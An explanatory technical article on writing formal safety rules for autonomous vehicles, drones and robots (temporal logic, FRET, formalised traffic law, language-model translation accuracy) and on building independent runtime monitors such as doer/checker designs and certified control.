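Even a simple limit can be coded incorrectly. Zizyte and colleagues found that the drone software ArduPilot exceeded its speed limit in normal operation, without any faulty input. Its actual speed was over the limit even though its speed along each of two axes was within it. If the yard vehicle moves at 5 m/s along both axes at once, its speed is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 m/s, and its stopping distance is 8.4 m. The check has to use the length of the velocity vector.

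The second fault is the missing absolute value, which lets a vehicle reversing at 6 m/s pass the check because its speed is read as −6 m/s. The third is a speed reading of NaN, which kept one robot that Hutchison and colleagues tested from detecting that it was over the limit.

Zizyte and colleagues suspect that the speed checks behind such faults looked like `!(speed < limit)`, which means "speed is not below the limit". That would explain the trouble with negative speeds but not with NaN, because `NaN < 5` is false, so `!(NaN < 5)` is true and the check would trip. The robot in the 2018 account behaved as if its check were `speed > limit`, which is false for NaN.

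| Check for speeding | Reading of 6 | Reading of −6 | Reading of NaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| `speed > 5` | trips | misses it | misses it |
| `!(speed < 5)` | trips | misses it | trips |
| `abs(speed) > 5` | trips | trips | misses it |
| `!(abs(speed) <= 5)` | trips | trips | trips |

The last version tests whether the reading is acceptable and treats everything else as a violation. It also works when only one component of the velocity is NaN, because arithmetic with NaN gives NaN, so the calculated speed is also NaN.

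### Rules about time

A comparison covers a single moment. To cover whole stretches of time, engineers use temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, write three of them as letters:

- `G p`, or "always p", means that *p* is true now and at every later moment.
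- `F p`, or "eventually p", means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.
- `p U q`, or "p until q", means that *q* becomes true at some point and *p* stays true until then.

Many papers write □ for `G` and ◇ for `F`. A version called signal temporal logic works with measured quantities, such as speed, and allows time bounds. `F[0,2] p` means that *p* becomes true within the next two seconds, and `G[0,2] p` means that *p* stays true for the next two seconds. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses signal temporal logic to check the planned movements of driverless cars against Chinese traffic law.

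If *v* is the vehicle's speed, the speed limit becomes:

`G(v <= 5)`

The second rule requires the vehicle to stop within two seconds of somebody pressing the emergency stop:

`G(estop -> F[0,2](v < 0.1))`

The arrow means "if–then", and the `G` in front makes the rule apply to every press. A speed below 0.1 m/s counts as stopped because a noisy sensor rarely reads exactly zero. The yard vehicle takes about 1.6 seconds to stop from 5 m/s but 2.3 seconds from 8 m/s, so if it is speeding when the button is pressed, it will probably break this rule as well.

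The third rule is for a car that has stopped for a school bus with its signals flashing. Waymo has already had to recall its driverless cars over their behaviour around school buses. The car must stay where it is until the signals are off:

`G(stopped_for_bus -> ((v < 0.1) U signals_off))`

This rule does not make the car stop in the first place, which needs a separate rule. `U` also requires the signals to turn off at some point, so if the bus breaks down with its signals on, the car can correctly wait forever and still violate the rule. A "weak until", often written `W`, drops that requirement. According to *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025), NASA's requirements tool FRET uses the weak version. Engineers who move a rule between tools should check which version each tool uses.

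Weak until also repairs the emergency-stop rule. As written, a vehicle could stop for an instant and drive off again without breaking it. The corrected rule keeps it still until somebody resets the button:

`G(estop -> F[0,2]((v < 0.1) W reset))`

### Measuring how close a rule is to breaking

A yes-or-no answer treats 4.9 m/s the same as 2 m/s. Signal temporal logic can also give a margin, which is positive when the rule holds and negative when it does not. (Research papers call this "robustness".) For the condition *v* ≤ 5, the margin is 5 − *v*. Four readings from the yard vehicle give:

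| Speed reading (m/s) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin (m/s) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

"Always" is only as good as its worst moment, so the margin of `G(v <= 5)` is the smallest of the four, −0.3. "Eventually" needs just one good moment and takes the largest, which here is 0.8. In the definitions that Sun and colleagues use, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Until" combines these operations:

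*margin of (p U q) = max over t₁ of min(margin of q at t₁, lowest margin of p up to t₁)*

For each moment *t₁* at which *q* might take over from *p*, the formula takes the weakest result up to that moment. It then takes the best of these results.

A vehicle moving at exactly 5.0 m/s obeys the rule *v* ≤ 5 with a margin of zero. *μDrive* (2024), which applies margins to traffic laws, treats a margin of zero as a violation. Under that definition, a vehicle designed to drive exactly at its limit would violate the rule.

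The same readings can also pass or fail depending on the duration the designers chose. The version that ignores an excess of up to 100 ms is:

`G(F[0,0.1](v <= 5))`

At every moment, the speed must either be within the limit or return to it within 100 ms. The 5.3 reading no longer counts as a violation because the next reading, 50 ms later, is 4.9. The margin is now at least 0.1 instead of −0.3. However, a vehicle whose speed alternated between 5.3 and 4.9 would pass indefinitely. Adding a second rule with no grace period, such as `G(v <= 5.5)`, limits how far the speed can briefly exceed the limit.

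Margins are useful for warnings because they shrink before a rule breaks, but they are hard to compare across rules. A rule that combines speed with distance might have margins of 0.2 m/s and 3 m, and taking the smaller number makes sense only if both are on a common scale. A single margin also doesn't show how long a violation lasts. With a 5 m/s limit, driving at 5.3 m/s gives a margin of −0.3 m/s whether it lasts for one reading or an hour.

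### True, false and not yet known

A monitor on a moving vehicle has only the readings so far. After 4.2 and 4.8, the verdict on the rule `G(v <= 5)` is "not yet known", because neither reading breaks the rule but the next one may. When the 5.3 arrives, the verdict becomes false and stays false whatever the vehicle does next.

| Rule | Can it become true while the system runs? | Can it become false? |
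|---|---|---|
| `G(v <= 5)` | No | Yes, at the first reading above 5 |
| `F(v < 0.1)` | Yes, when the vehicle stops | No |
| `F[0,2](v < 0.1)` | Yes, when the vehicle stops in time | Yes, after two seconds |

The second row is easy to misuse in a safety rule. If a rule requires a vehicle to "eventually" stop after an emergency, a vehicle that is still driving an hour later has not broken it, because it could still stop. No monitor can report a violation of such a rule, so every "eventually" in a safety rule needs a deadline.

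When a rule has a deadline, the check becomes a countdown. *ProbGuard* (2025) checks traffic laws this way, such as a rule that a car must start moving within a fixed time after a light turns green. For the yard vehicle's emergency stop, the count would start at 40 and fall by one with each 50 ms reading. The monitor reports a violation if the count reaches zero before the vehicle has stopped.

Recorded logs need the third verdict too. If somebody presses the emergency stop one second before a log ends, and the vehicle is still slowing down at the end, the log does not show whether the vehicle stopped in time. Software that can report only "pass" or "fail" will misreport this case.

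### Patterns and structured English

Most safety rules follow a few common patterns: something never happens, something is always true, one event must be followed by another, or one event must be preceded by another. Zizyte and colleagues recommend starting from published collections of such patterns, including a 1999 collection by Matthew Dwyer and colleagues. An engineer picks a pattern and fills in the conditions, which is easier than writing a formula from scratch.

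FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, applies the same idea to whole sentences. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, places it midway between ordinary language and full logic. The engineer writes a sentence in fixed fields, and FRET turns it into temporal logic. The three rules would look roughly like this:

| Scope | Condition | Component | Timing | Response |
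|---|---|---|---|---|
| in loading area | | Vehicle shall | always | satisfy speed ≤ 5 |
| | upon emergency stop | Vehicle shall | within 2 seconds | satisfy stopped |
| | upon stopping for bus | Car shall | until signals off | satisfy stopped |

In the formulas FRET generates, "upon" applies when a condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies at every moment it is true. Suppose somebody holds the emergency stop down for ten seconds, and the vehicle stops after 1.5 seconds but drives off again at five. The first stop satisfies the "upon" version of the rule, but the "whenever" version requires the vehicle to stop again within two seconds.

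*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) notes that FRET assumes "eventually" when the timing field is left blank, so no monitor can detect a violation of the rule. That may be acceptable for a goal such as grasping an object, but a speed limit needs "always".

Farrell and colleagues used FRET on four systems. For an aircraft engine controller, they began with 14 written requirements and 20 test cases from an industrial partner and ended with 42 formal requirements. The 28 new ones came from discussions with experts and from the test cases. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they built monitors from the FRET requirements that detected violations while the system was running.

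In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) took ten weeks to turn 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal rules. The requirements came from a hazard analysis of a robot that helps people dress, and the work included about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. Several of the original requirements turned out to mean the same thing.

The expert also had to put numbers on vague words. "Timely" became "within 30 seconds" in one rule and "within 5 ticks" of the system's clock in another, while "high accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The expert based these numbers on experience of laboratory experiments, which is a sensible source. But formal notation can make the numbers look better founded than they are, so each rule should include a note of where its numbers came from.

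The 0.9 is also difficult to monitor, because one missed detection doesn't show whether a robot meets a 90 per cent target. Checking that takes many cases, so a requirement of this kind cannot trigger the brakes. Probabilities are still useful for analysing a design, and *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes how FRET came to support them.

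The word "immediately" also needs care. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that in FRET it means within the same step of the model's clock, which does not show that a physical robot can respond without delay. If the yard vehicle had to stop "immediately", it would break the rule every time.

FRET can also check whether any system could obey all the rules at once. One rule for the dressing robot required it to confirm a command immediately if there was ambiguity or risk. Others required it to use more than one form of communication before confirming, for instance when speech was incomplete. When both conditions arose, the robot could not meet both requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but did not report whether it removed every conflict, and some of their other checks ran out of time.

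The yard vehicle has a conflict like this, which is much better to find while writing the rules than while the vehicle is operating. One of its candidate invariants says it must never stand in the forklift lane for more than 10 seconds. If somebody presses the emergency stop while the vehicle is in the lane and does not reset it for a minute, the vehicle has to break either this rule or the rule that it stays stopped until the reset.

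### Traffic law as logic

Traffic law was written for people, who know roughly what "approaching" or "foggy" means, but researchers have translated parts of it into formulas by hand. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues formalised German motorway rules in 2020 by extracting the rules, making them concrete, defining the basic conditions and then assembling the formulas.

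The second step can change what the law requires. One Chinese rule prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, although those turning right may go if they do not obstruct others. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, if a car is not turning right and is less than 2 m from the stop line or junction at a red light, it must be moving slower than 0.5 m/s within three seconds. The 2 m, three seconds and 0.5 m/s are adjustable constants that do not appear in the law and were added to make it less vague.

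This formula does not quite match the law. Suppose a car is 1.9 m from the line, travelling at 5 m/s, and brakes at 4 m/s². It stops in 1.25 seconds, within the three seconds the formula allows, but 1.2 m past the line, so it satisfies the formula even though it has run a red light. A closer translation would also forbid the car from crossing the line while the light is red.

The right-turn part has a different problem. The law permits these cars to go, but the formula requires them to be moving faster than 0.5 m/s within two seconds if no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within 20 m. A cautious car that waits would therefore violate the formula.

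Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, keep to a narrower form of rule, in which certain conditions now limit the car's speed at the next step. They avoid "eventually" and "until" altogether. Each stretch of road has its own speed limit, and a second rule covers the approach to a slower stretch:

*braking distance from current speed ≤ distance to the slower stretch + braking distance from its limit*

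If the yard vehicle comes from a road with a limit of 8 m/s, its braking distance at that speed is 8.0 m, compared with 3.1 m at 5 m/s. It must therefore start slowing down at least 4.9 m before the loading area, and earlier if there is any delay in braking. If the rule applied only inside the area, the vehicle could arrive at 8 m/s and violate it immediately.

Many traffic rules also depend on context. A school zone may have a lower limit only at certain hours or while its lights are flashing, which might be written as:

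`G((in_school_zone & zone_active) -> v <= zone_limit)`

An if–then rule is satisfied whenever its "if" part is false. If the camera misses the flashing lights, `zone_active` will be false and the monitor will find no violation, however fast the car is going. A safer version applies the lower limit unless the car has positive evidence that the zone is inactive. This will sometimes slow the car down unnecessarily.

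Choosing the rules that apply to a situation is a separate problem. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the legality of one left turn can depend on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules together. A keyword search about a work zone may also return general speed limits and miss the ones specific to work zones. Laws differ between places and change on fixed dates, so each formal rule needs a record of where and when it applies.

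### Language models as translators

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can write them. The results vary widely, partly because the tasks differed between tests.

Newcomb and Ochoa had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, producing 450 formulas. The share that was right on the first attempt ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and defining a basic condition badly (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system broke the requirement, which is the worst kind of error for a monitor because it would raise no alarm.

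One short requirement caused much of the trouble, with only 17 per cent of first attempts correct. It allowed a manual override except in two situations. Models often wrote "if neither situation applies, override is permitted", which doesn't forbid override when one does apply. The same mistake with the yard vehicle would turn "the vehicle may exceed 5 m/s only outside the loading area" into "if the vehicle is outside the loading area, it may exceed 5 m/s". A vehicle doing 8 m/s inside the loading area would satisfy the second version.

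Traffic law was harder for GPT-4.1. Zin and colleagues asked it to translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, a logic programming language. It got 55 to 75 per cent right, depending on the method, and did best when instructed to work through the meaning and the road scene first. It often left "safe distance" as a named condition without a number. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, and rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent bans.

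*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a much lower figure. GPT-4o translated only 8.3 per cent of requirements correctly without examples and 14.7 per cent with five. It failed mainly because it used signal names that did not match the ones provided, or made up new ones. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the models could define their own conditions. A monitor needs the system's real signal names, so the stricter test is closer to the actual job. GPT-4o is also much older than GPT 5.2, which may explain part of the gap.

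| Test | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Software requirements to temporal logic, six models | 63–83% on the first attempt |
| Zin and colleagues | German traffic rules to Prolog, GPT-4.1 | 55–75% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Requirements to temporal logic with given signal names, GPT-4o | 8.3–14.7% |

Several methods reduce the errors. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that small models improve substantially when they are shown relevant examples and their output is forced to follow the logic's grammar. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. With accuracy targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, it translated 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent of instructions correctly and asked for help in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The test instructions resembled the ones used to set it up, so these rates may not hold for a new kind of rule.

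Jian and colleagues tested a different step, matching 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the situations they cover. An unaided model found about 96 per cent of the right situations, but only 19 per cent of its choices were right. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87 per cent of its choices were right, but it found only 39 per cent of the right situations. Their own method, which trains the model on a structured list of traffic situations, found 95 per cent of the right situations, and 76 per cent of its choices were right. For a safety rule, missing a situation is usually worse than including one too many, but a monitor that applies the wrong laws will keep intervening unnecessarily.

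GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT 5.2 are all about a year old or more, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. Models are already useful for first drafts. But even at 99 per cent accuracy, a set of 117 rules would contain about one wrong formula on average, which someone would have to find.

### Checking that the rule means what was intended

Rereading a formula is not enough to check that it states the intended rule. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reports from tests with people that temporal-logic rules are not inherently easy to understand, and that experts in formal methods were overconfident about how readable the rules are.

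A more reliable check is to write short sequences of events, have someone who knows the yard decide what the verdict should be, and then run the formula on them. For the corrected emergency-stop rule, the set might include these:

| Sequence | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button and the vehicle drives at 4 m/s | No violation so far |
| The vehicle stops 1.9 seconds after the press and stays still until the reset | No violation so far |
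| The vehicle stops 2.1 seconds after the press | Violation |
| The vehicle stops after 1.5 seconds and drives off at 5 seconds without a reset | Violation |
| The speed reading becomes NaN at the press and stays NaN | Violation after 2 seconds |
| The log ends 1 second after the press with the vehicle still moving | Not yet known |

The original version of the rule would pass the fourth sequence, since the vehicle did stop within two seconds.

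## Building a monitor independent of the system it watches

Designers usually have a separate monitor check the safety rules while the vehicle is moving. The driving program already has the speed reading and the limit, but a fault that makes it exceed the limit can also disable its own check, as a NaN reading did in one robot. Designers therefore try to ensure that no single fault can disable both the driving program and the monitor.

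### Doer and checker

In a doer/checker design, a complex component (the doer) drives the vehicle, and a simpler one (the checker) can override it. Koopman (2018) also calls this a "safety bag" in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Koopman and Wagner call it a monitor/actuator pair, which can be confusing because their "actuator" is the driving software, not the brakes.

Designers build the pair roughly in this order:

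1. They assume that the doer will sometimes be wrong. It may use machine learning that nobody can fully verify, so the safety argument does not rely on it.
2. They give every safety requirement to the checker.
3. They define a region of safe behaviour that is simple to check, even if it leaves out some behaviour that would also be safe. For the yard vehicle, "never above 5 m/s anywhere on the site" is simpler than a limit that varies with visibility.
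4. They build the checker from conventional software, to a higher safety integrity level than the doer. This level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously engineers must design and test a component.
5. They connect the checker to something that can make the vehicle safe, such as the brakes.

As long as the checker works, a mistake by the doer makes the vehicle drive badly but not dangerously. Koopman and Wagner call such mistakes "drivability problems".

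They name the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator as the first unmanned vehicle to use their safety monitor. It had a target weight of 8.5 tonnes and a target speed of 80 km/h. It would need about 68 m to stop from that speed if it braked like the yard vehicle. The monitor shut the vehicle down when it went too fast, whatever the driving software was trying to do. Overspeed suits this design unusually well because the checker only has to compare the measured speed with a fixed limit. For other hazards, Koopman and Wagner warn that designers must be "clever in defining what 'safe' means".

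Giving every safety requirement to the checker also has a drawback. If the designers forget a rule, nothing enforces it, because they built the doer assuming the checker would handle safety. A yard vehicle whose checker covers only speed can still drive off while someone is loading it.

The checker has to be small because proving software correct takes so much work. In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues give the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines whose proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* describes R2U2, a general-purpose monitor for temporal-logic rules. Its developers rewrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and proved that it evaluates each logical operator correctly. Such a proof doesn't show that the rules themselves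 are right, so a wrong rule will still give wrong verdicts.

Some designs add a backup controller. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses as its reference a "doer/checker/fallback" structure in which the checker examines the driving software's intermediate results as well as its final output.

### Where the monitor runs

| Place | What the monitor can observe | Main weakness |
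|---|---|---|
| Inside the driving program | Any internal variable | It crashes or hangs along with the program |
| Separate program on the same computer | Values the driving program shares | One processor failure can stop both |
| Separate unit on the message bus | Messages between components | It misses anything that never reaches the bus |
| Separate unit with its own sensor | Its own measurements and the bus messages | It costs more and adds parts that can fail |

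No single monitor location is best for every fault. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) simulated an automatic emergency braking system with monitors at several levels. One of the injected faults was detectable only at the braking controller. When messages on the vehicle's network arrived late, the network monitor detected the problem much earlier than the controller monitor. In the yard vehicle, a bus monitor could detect late speed readings but could miss an error inside the brake controller.

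Designers also have to get data out of the driving program, and Goodloe compares two methods. Engineers can add code that reports events as they happen, but this may change the program's timing, and regulators may require them to recertify the program. Or the monitor can sample the program's variables at intervals, which disturbs the program less but can miss brief changes. For example, a monitor that samples every 50 ms may miss a 20 ms release of the brakes.

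A monitor can be passive, so that it only reports violations, or active, so that it can also intervene. A passive monitor is easier to add to an existing vehicle because its mistakes cannot stop the vehicle or make it swerve. But a passive monitor can prevent harm only if someone acts on its reports in time.

### Passive and active monitors on the bus

EgMon, a passive monitor from 2015, was an early test of how much a monitor could detect from bus traffic alone. Its developers were working with an autonomous research vehicle and wanted a method that would also suit purchased components whose code they could not change. EgMon read the network messages and turned the current values into true-or-false statements. On the yard vehicle, a message giving the speed as 5.3 m/s would make "speed is above 5 m/s" true.

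EgMon then checked combinations of these facts against safety requirements written in a temporal logic with time limits. It was an "eager" monitor, meaning that it reported a violation as soon as one could be determined from the data. If a rule requires the brakes to stay on for two seconds and they release after half a second, an eager monitor reports the violation at the half-second mark instead of waiting for the two seconds to end.

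EgMon found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), a dissertation on monitoring such components, also replayed bus logs in real time to show that a small embedded monitor could keep up. These results are good evidence that a bus monitor can find violations that testers would otherwise have to look for by hand, but a replayed log cannot show whether a monitor would have stopped a moving vehicle in time.

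Soon afterwards, Daian, Manja and colleagues (2016) built a prototype active monitor called RV-ECU, a separate control unit on the vehicle's bus that could respond to violations as well as detect them. It acted alone in simple cases and worked with special message-sending software on other units in the rest. Manufacturers could also send it new rules after selling the vehicle. This would help when traffic laws change, although each update could also introduce a wrong limit.

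*SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobbyist computer, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle on public roads. It checked 60 rules 85 times a second for two hours, completed all 612,000 cycles on time, and detected 23 violations. Some of these may have been near misses, since the paper describes them as cases where the vehicle "approached or crossed" a limit. The count also excludes any violations the monitor missed.

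According to *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), the robotaxi company Zoox has a "robot monitor" that keeps an overall assessment of the health of the vehicle's hardware and software. Health monitoring is useful, but it does not replace safety invariants.

### Monitors on the flight computer

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) put its drone monitors on the same computer as the flight software. In 2017, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues reported on about a year of this work in *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*. They wrote the monitors' rules in Lola, a language that treats each signal as a stream of values and calculates new streams from it.

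One rule checked the drone's position. For each pair of successive readings, it compared the distance between the two GPS positions with the distance the drone could have covered at its measured speed:

*GPS distance − speed × time > 1 m*

The monitor's rule for reporting an invalid GPS signal works for sudden jumps in position but not for gradual errors. Readings arrived 50 times a second, so the reported position of a hovering drone could drift by half a metre per reading, or 25 m in a second, without the monitor reporting an error. Other rules checked how often signals arrived, recognised phases of flight from the drone's speed and set a 20-second limit for landing.

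The flight software had no message bus, so the researchers connected the monitor to the software's logging system. On a test rig with a real flight computer and a simulated world, the main flight programs kept running at their normal 50 cycles a second. When the monitor processed readings in batches of 100, the rates shifted to at most 50.3. This shows that the monitor placed little load on the computer. The monitor is still not independent, because it fails if the computer fails and gets no data if the logging system fails.

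DLR has since moved from the test rig to real flights. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2026) reports flight tests of monitors that check whether a drone stays inside a permitted area and on its planned path. Schirmer also uses monitors to safeguard machine-learning components.

NASA's Copilot, which Goodloe described in 2016, deals more directly with the problem of sharing a computer. It generates monitors that use a fixed amount of memory and a fixed time per step, so each can run in its own partition, for which the operating system reserves memory and processor time. If the flight software fills its memory or hangs, it cannot use the monitor's share, and a slow monitor cannot delay the flight software.

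In one case study, Copilot checked whether planned manoeuvres would keep two aircraft safely apart, typically by at least 5 nautical miles. The monitor needed the planned manoeuvre, its own aircraft's position and the other aircraft's broadcast data. A partition cannot protect the monitor from incorrect broadcasts, and Goodloe's group was still working out how to express assumptions about how reliable that data is. A partition also doesn't help if the processor fails, and Goodloe says that the most reliable systems need duplicate hardware.

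### What the monitor can share

A wheel-speed sensor stuck at 3 m/s gives every program that reads it the same wrong speed. If the yard vehicle's checker shares this sensor with the driving program, it will miss the speeding even if it has its own computer, battery and verified code.

A rough calculation shows how much this one shared part matters:

*violations per hour = doer errors per hour × share the checker misses + shared sensor failures per hour*

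Suppose the driving program tries to speed once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of these attempts. If the two failures are independent, the car speeds once per million hours. If both also rely on a speed sensor that sticks at a low reading once in 100,000 hours, that adds ten violations per million hours, for a total of 11. Making the checker ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 10.1.

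A second sensor helps most if it works differently from the first. Two wheel sensors will both read low if the wheels slide, but a radar that measures speed over the ground will not. The checker can compare the higher of the wheel and radar readings with the limit. If either sensor sticks at a high reading, the vehicle will stop unnecessarily, but in a yard that is usually better than failing to stop when it is speeding.

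| Shared part | How it can defeat the checker | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed sensor | Both programs get the same wrong reading | A second sensor of a different type |
| Processor | A hang stops both programs | A separate processor |
| Power supply | The checker loses power while the vehicle is moving | Brakes that need power to stay off |
| Map or configuration file | Both programs use the same wrong limit | A separately stored limit |
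| Connection to the brakes | The driving program blocks or delays the stop command | A direct line from the checker to the brakes |

Some shared failures are worse than others. If the brakes need power to stay off, a power cut stops the vehicle even though it disables both computers. A voltage spike is more dangerous because it could corrupt both computers and leave the brakes off.

### How an independent monitor fails

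A monitor with its own hardware can still miss a violation if it shares data with the system it watches. Suppose a map gives the yard's speed limit as 8 m/s instead of 5. The driving program follows the map, and a monitor that reads the same map finds no violation. A second copy of the map does not help if both copies came from the same supplier. In the yard, a fixed limit of 5 m/s inside the monitor solves the problem. A car needs more than a fixed limit, because no single limit suits both a motorway and a school zone. One option is to compare the map with the speed signs that the camera reads and apply the lower limit when they differ.

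Monitors can also depend on the driving software's perception, the part that turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions. *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, 2020) presents a checker that tests each planned path for two dangers, hitting an obstacle and leaving the road. Such a checker can catch a bad plan, but if it gets obstacle positions from software that has missed a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian looks clear. Mehmed also proposed judging monitors by which classes of real accidents they could handle, which is a good way to expose this weakness.

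An assumption can stop being true as well. The yard vehicle's stopping distance of 4.6 m assumes that it slows by 4 m/s each second. On wet ground it might slow by only 2 m/s each second, which raises the distance to 7.8 m. The monitor would still use 4.6 m, and the vehicle would hit a person 4.7 m away at about 3.5 m/s without exceeding its speed limit.

The rule itself can also be wrong. The DLR paper's printed version of the 20-second landing rule sets the timer to zero whenever the drone is in its landing state. The alarm requires the drone to be in that state with the timer above 20 seconds, so it can never go off. The paper's fuel warning calculates the share of fuel used but treats it as the share remaining, so it would call for an urgent refill at the start of the flight. These may be slips in the printed listing, but a monitor built from it would have both faults.

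A test sequence in which the landing takes 25 seconds would reveal the first fault. Goodloe also recommends proving simple facts that should hold for any correct version of a rule. For the aircraft rule, Copilot's prover confirmed that the verdict stays the same when the two aircraft swap places.

### No simple checker for perception

The yard vehicle's checker can measure speed with a simple sensor, but detecting people is much harder, and driving software generally uses machine learning to do it. Koopman's slides recommend conventional validation for control software and a doer/checker pair for planning, but show only three question marks for machine-learned perception.

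Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three, because an honest and sound monitor needs perception too complex to verify.

A simple monitor, such as one that brakes whenever a lidar detects enough points close ahead, has trouble in snow. With a low threshold it will brake for snowflakes, but with a high one it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is no longer simple. Existing systems give up one property or another. Automatic emergency braking, for example, is useful but not sound, because it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

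A monitor can still check perception for obvious mistakes. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks the output of object detectors and trackers against rules about time and space. For example, a rule might require that a pedestrian in the middle of one camera image also appear in the next. This would catch a detector that loses a pedestrian, but not one that never found the pedestrian.

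*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor for incorrect behaviour with one for scenes unlike those from development and testing. An unfamiliar scene is a good reason to slow down, but perception can also fail in ordinary scenes. Koopman's examples include a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole.

Predicting when perception will be wrong is difficult. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared several monitors designed to do this. Two standard machine-learning methods improved safety no more than a monitor that raised alarms at random, and they raised so many false alarms that the driving functions would have disengaged frequently. The paper's own monitor, which uses human-readable rules, interrupted the vehicle less because it had far fewer false alarms, but it left about as much hazard as the others.

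### Monitoring assumptions

Another reply to the objection is to check whether the conditions behind the safety argument still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers can prove that it does this safely, but only under assumptions about its motion and its sensors. The authors list six, some of which matter only at certain times:

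| Assumption | Obstacle detected | No obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is in a state that the proof covers | matters | matters |
| It responds to commands as the model predicts | matters | matters |
| Errors in the pipeline's distance and direction are small | matters | matters |
| Errors in the obstacle's distance are small | matters | irrelevant |
| The detector misses no obstacles | irrelevant | matters |
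| The detector reports no false obstacles | matters | irrelevant |

The paper's logical formula swaps the last two assumptions, which contradicts the explanation next to it. A monitor built from the formula would ignore missed obstacles whenever the detector found none, which is when they matter.

The vehicle cannot directly observe whether most of these assumptions hold, so each monitor gives a level of confidence. Two of these levels can be multiplied only if the assumptions are independent. When two assumptions each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 81 per cent if they are independent, 90 per cent if they always fail together, and 80 per cent if they never fail together. Detecting an obstacle and estimating its distance are not independent, because murky water can spoil both.

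A failed assumption is not always dangerous. On wet ground, the yard vehicle needs 7.8 m to stop from 5 m/s but only about 0.6 m from 1 m/s. A monitor that stopped the vehicle for every failed assumption would often do so needlessly.

Ruchkin and colleagues proposed this method in a position paper and did not test how well it works. It seems most promising for assumptions that another instrument can check, such as how strongly the brakes slow the vehicle. Estimating whether the detector has missed an obstacle is still a perception problem.

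### Making the driving software supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call certified control. The driving software must prove to the checker that its next action is safe. The software chooses an action, such as continuing straight ahead, selects sensor readings that support it, and sends both to the checker as a "certificate". The sensors sign their readings cryptographically before the software receives them, so it cannot alter them without detection. If the evidence is not good enough, the checker blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

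The method works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. When a lidar beam reflects off a distant surface, nothing solid stands between the lidar and that surface. Enough of these beams, spread across the lane, show that the lane is clear. The checker only has to test whether the reflection points cover the lane and whether any gap between them is too wide.

Because the beams spread, the permitted gap grows with distance. The researchers' setting would reveal an obstacle 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m or 90 cm wide at 96 m, roughly the stopping distance from 70 mph. At the yard vehicle's 4.7 m, the same setting would reveal anything wider than about 4.5 cm, such as a person's leg. At 96 m, it would reveal a car but could miss a motorcycle.

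In snow, the driving software has to leave the snowflakes out of its evidence. If it mistakes a branch for snow and leaves it out too, the missing points create a gap and the checker rejects the certificate. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The checker accepted the clear path through the confetti and rejected the path with the cables.

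The monitor took 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the driving side. Most of the driving code came from general-purpose libraries, and the researchers wrote only 167 lines of it, so the ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. But the driving side was also far simpler than real driving software.

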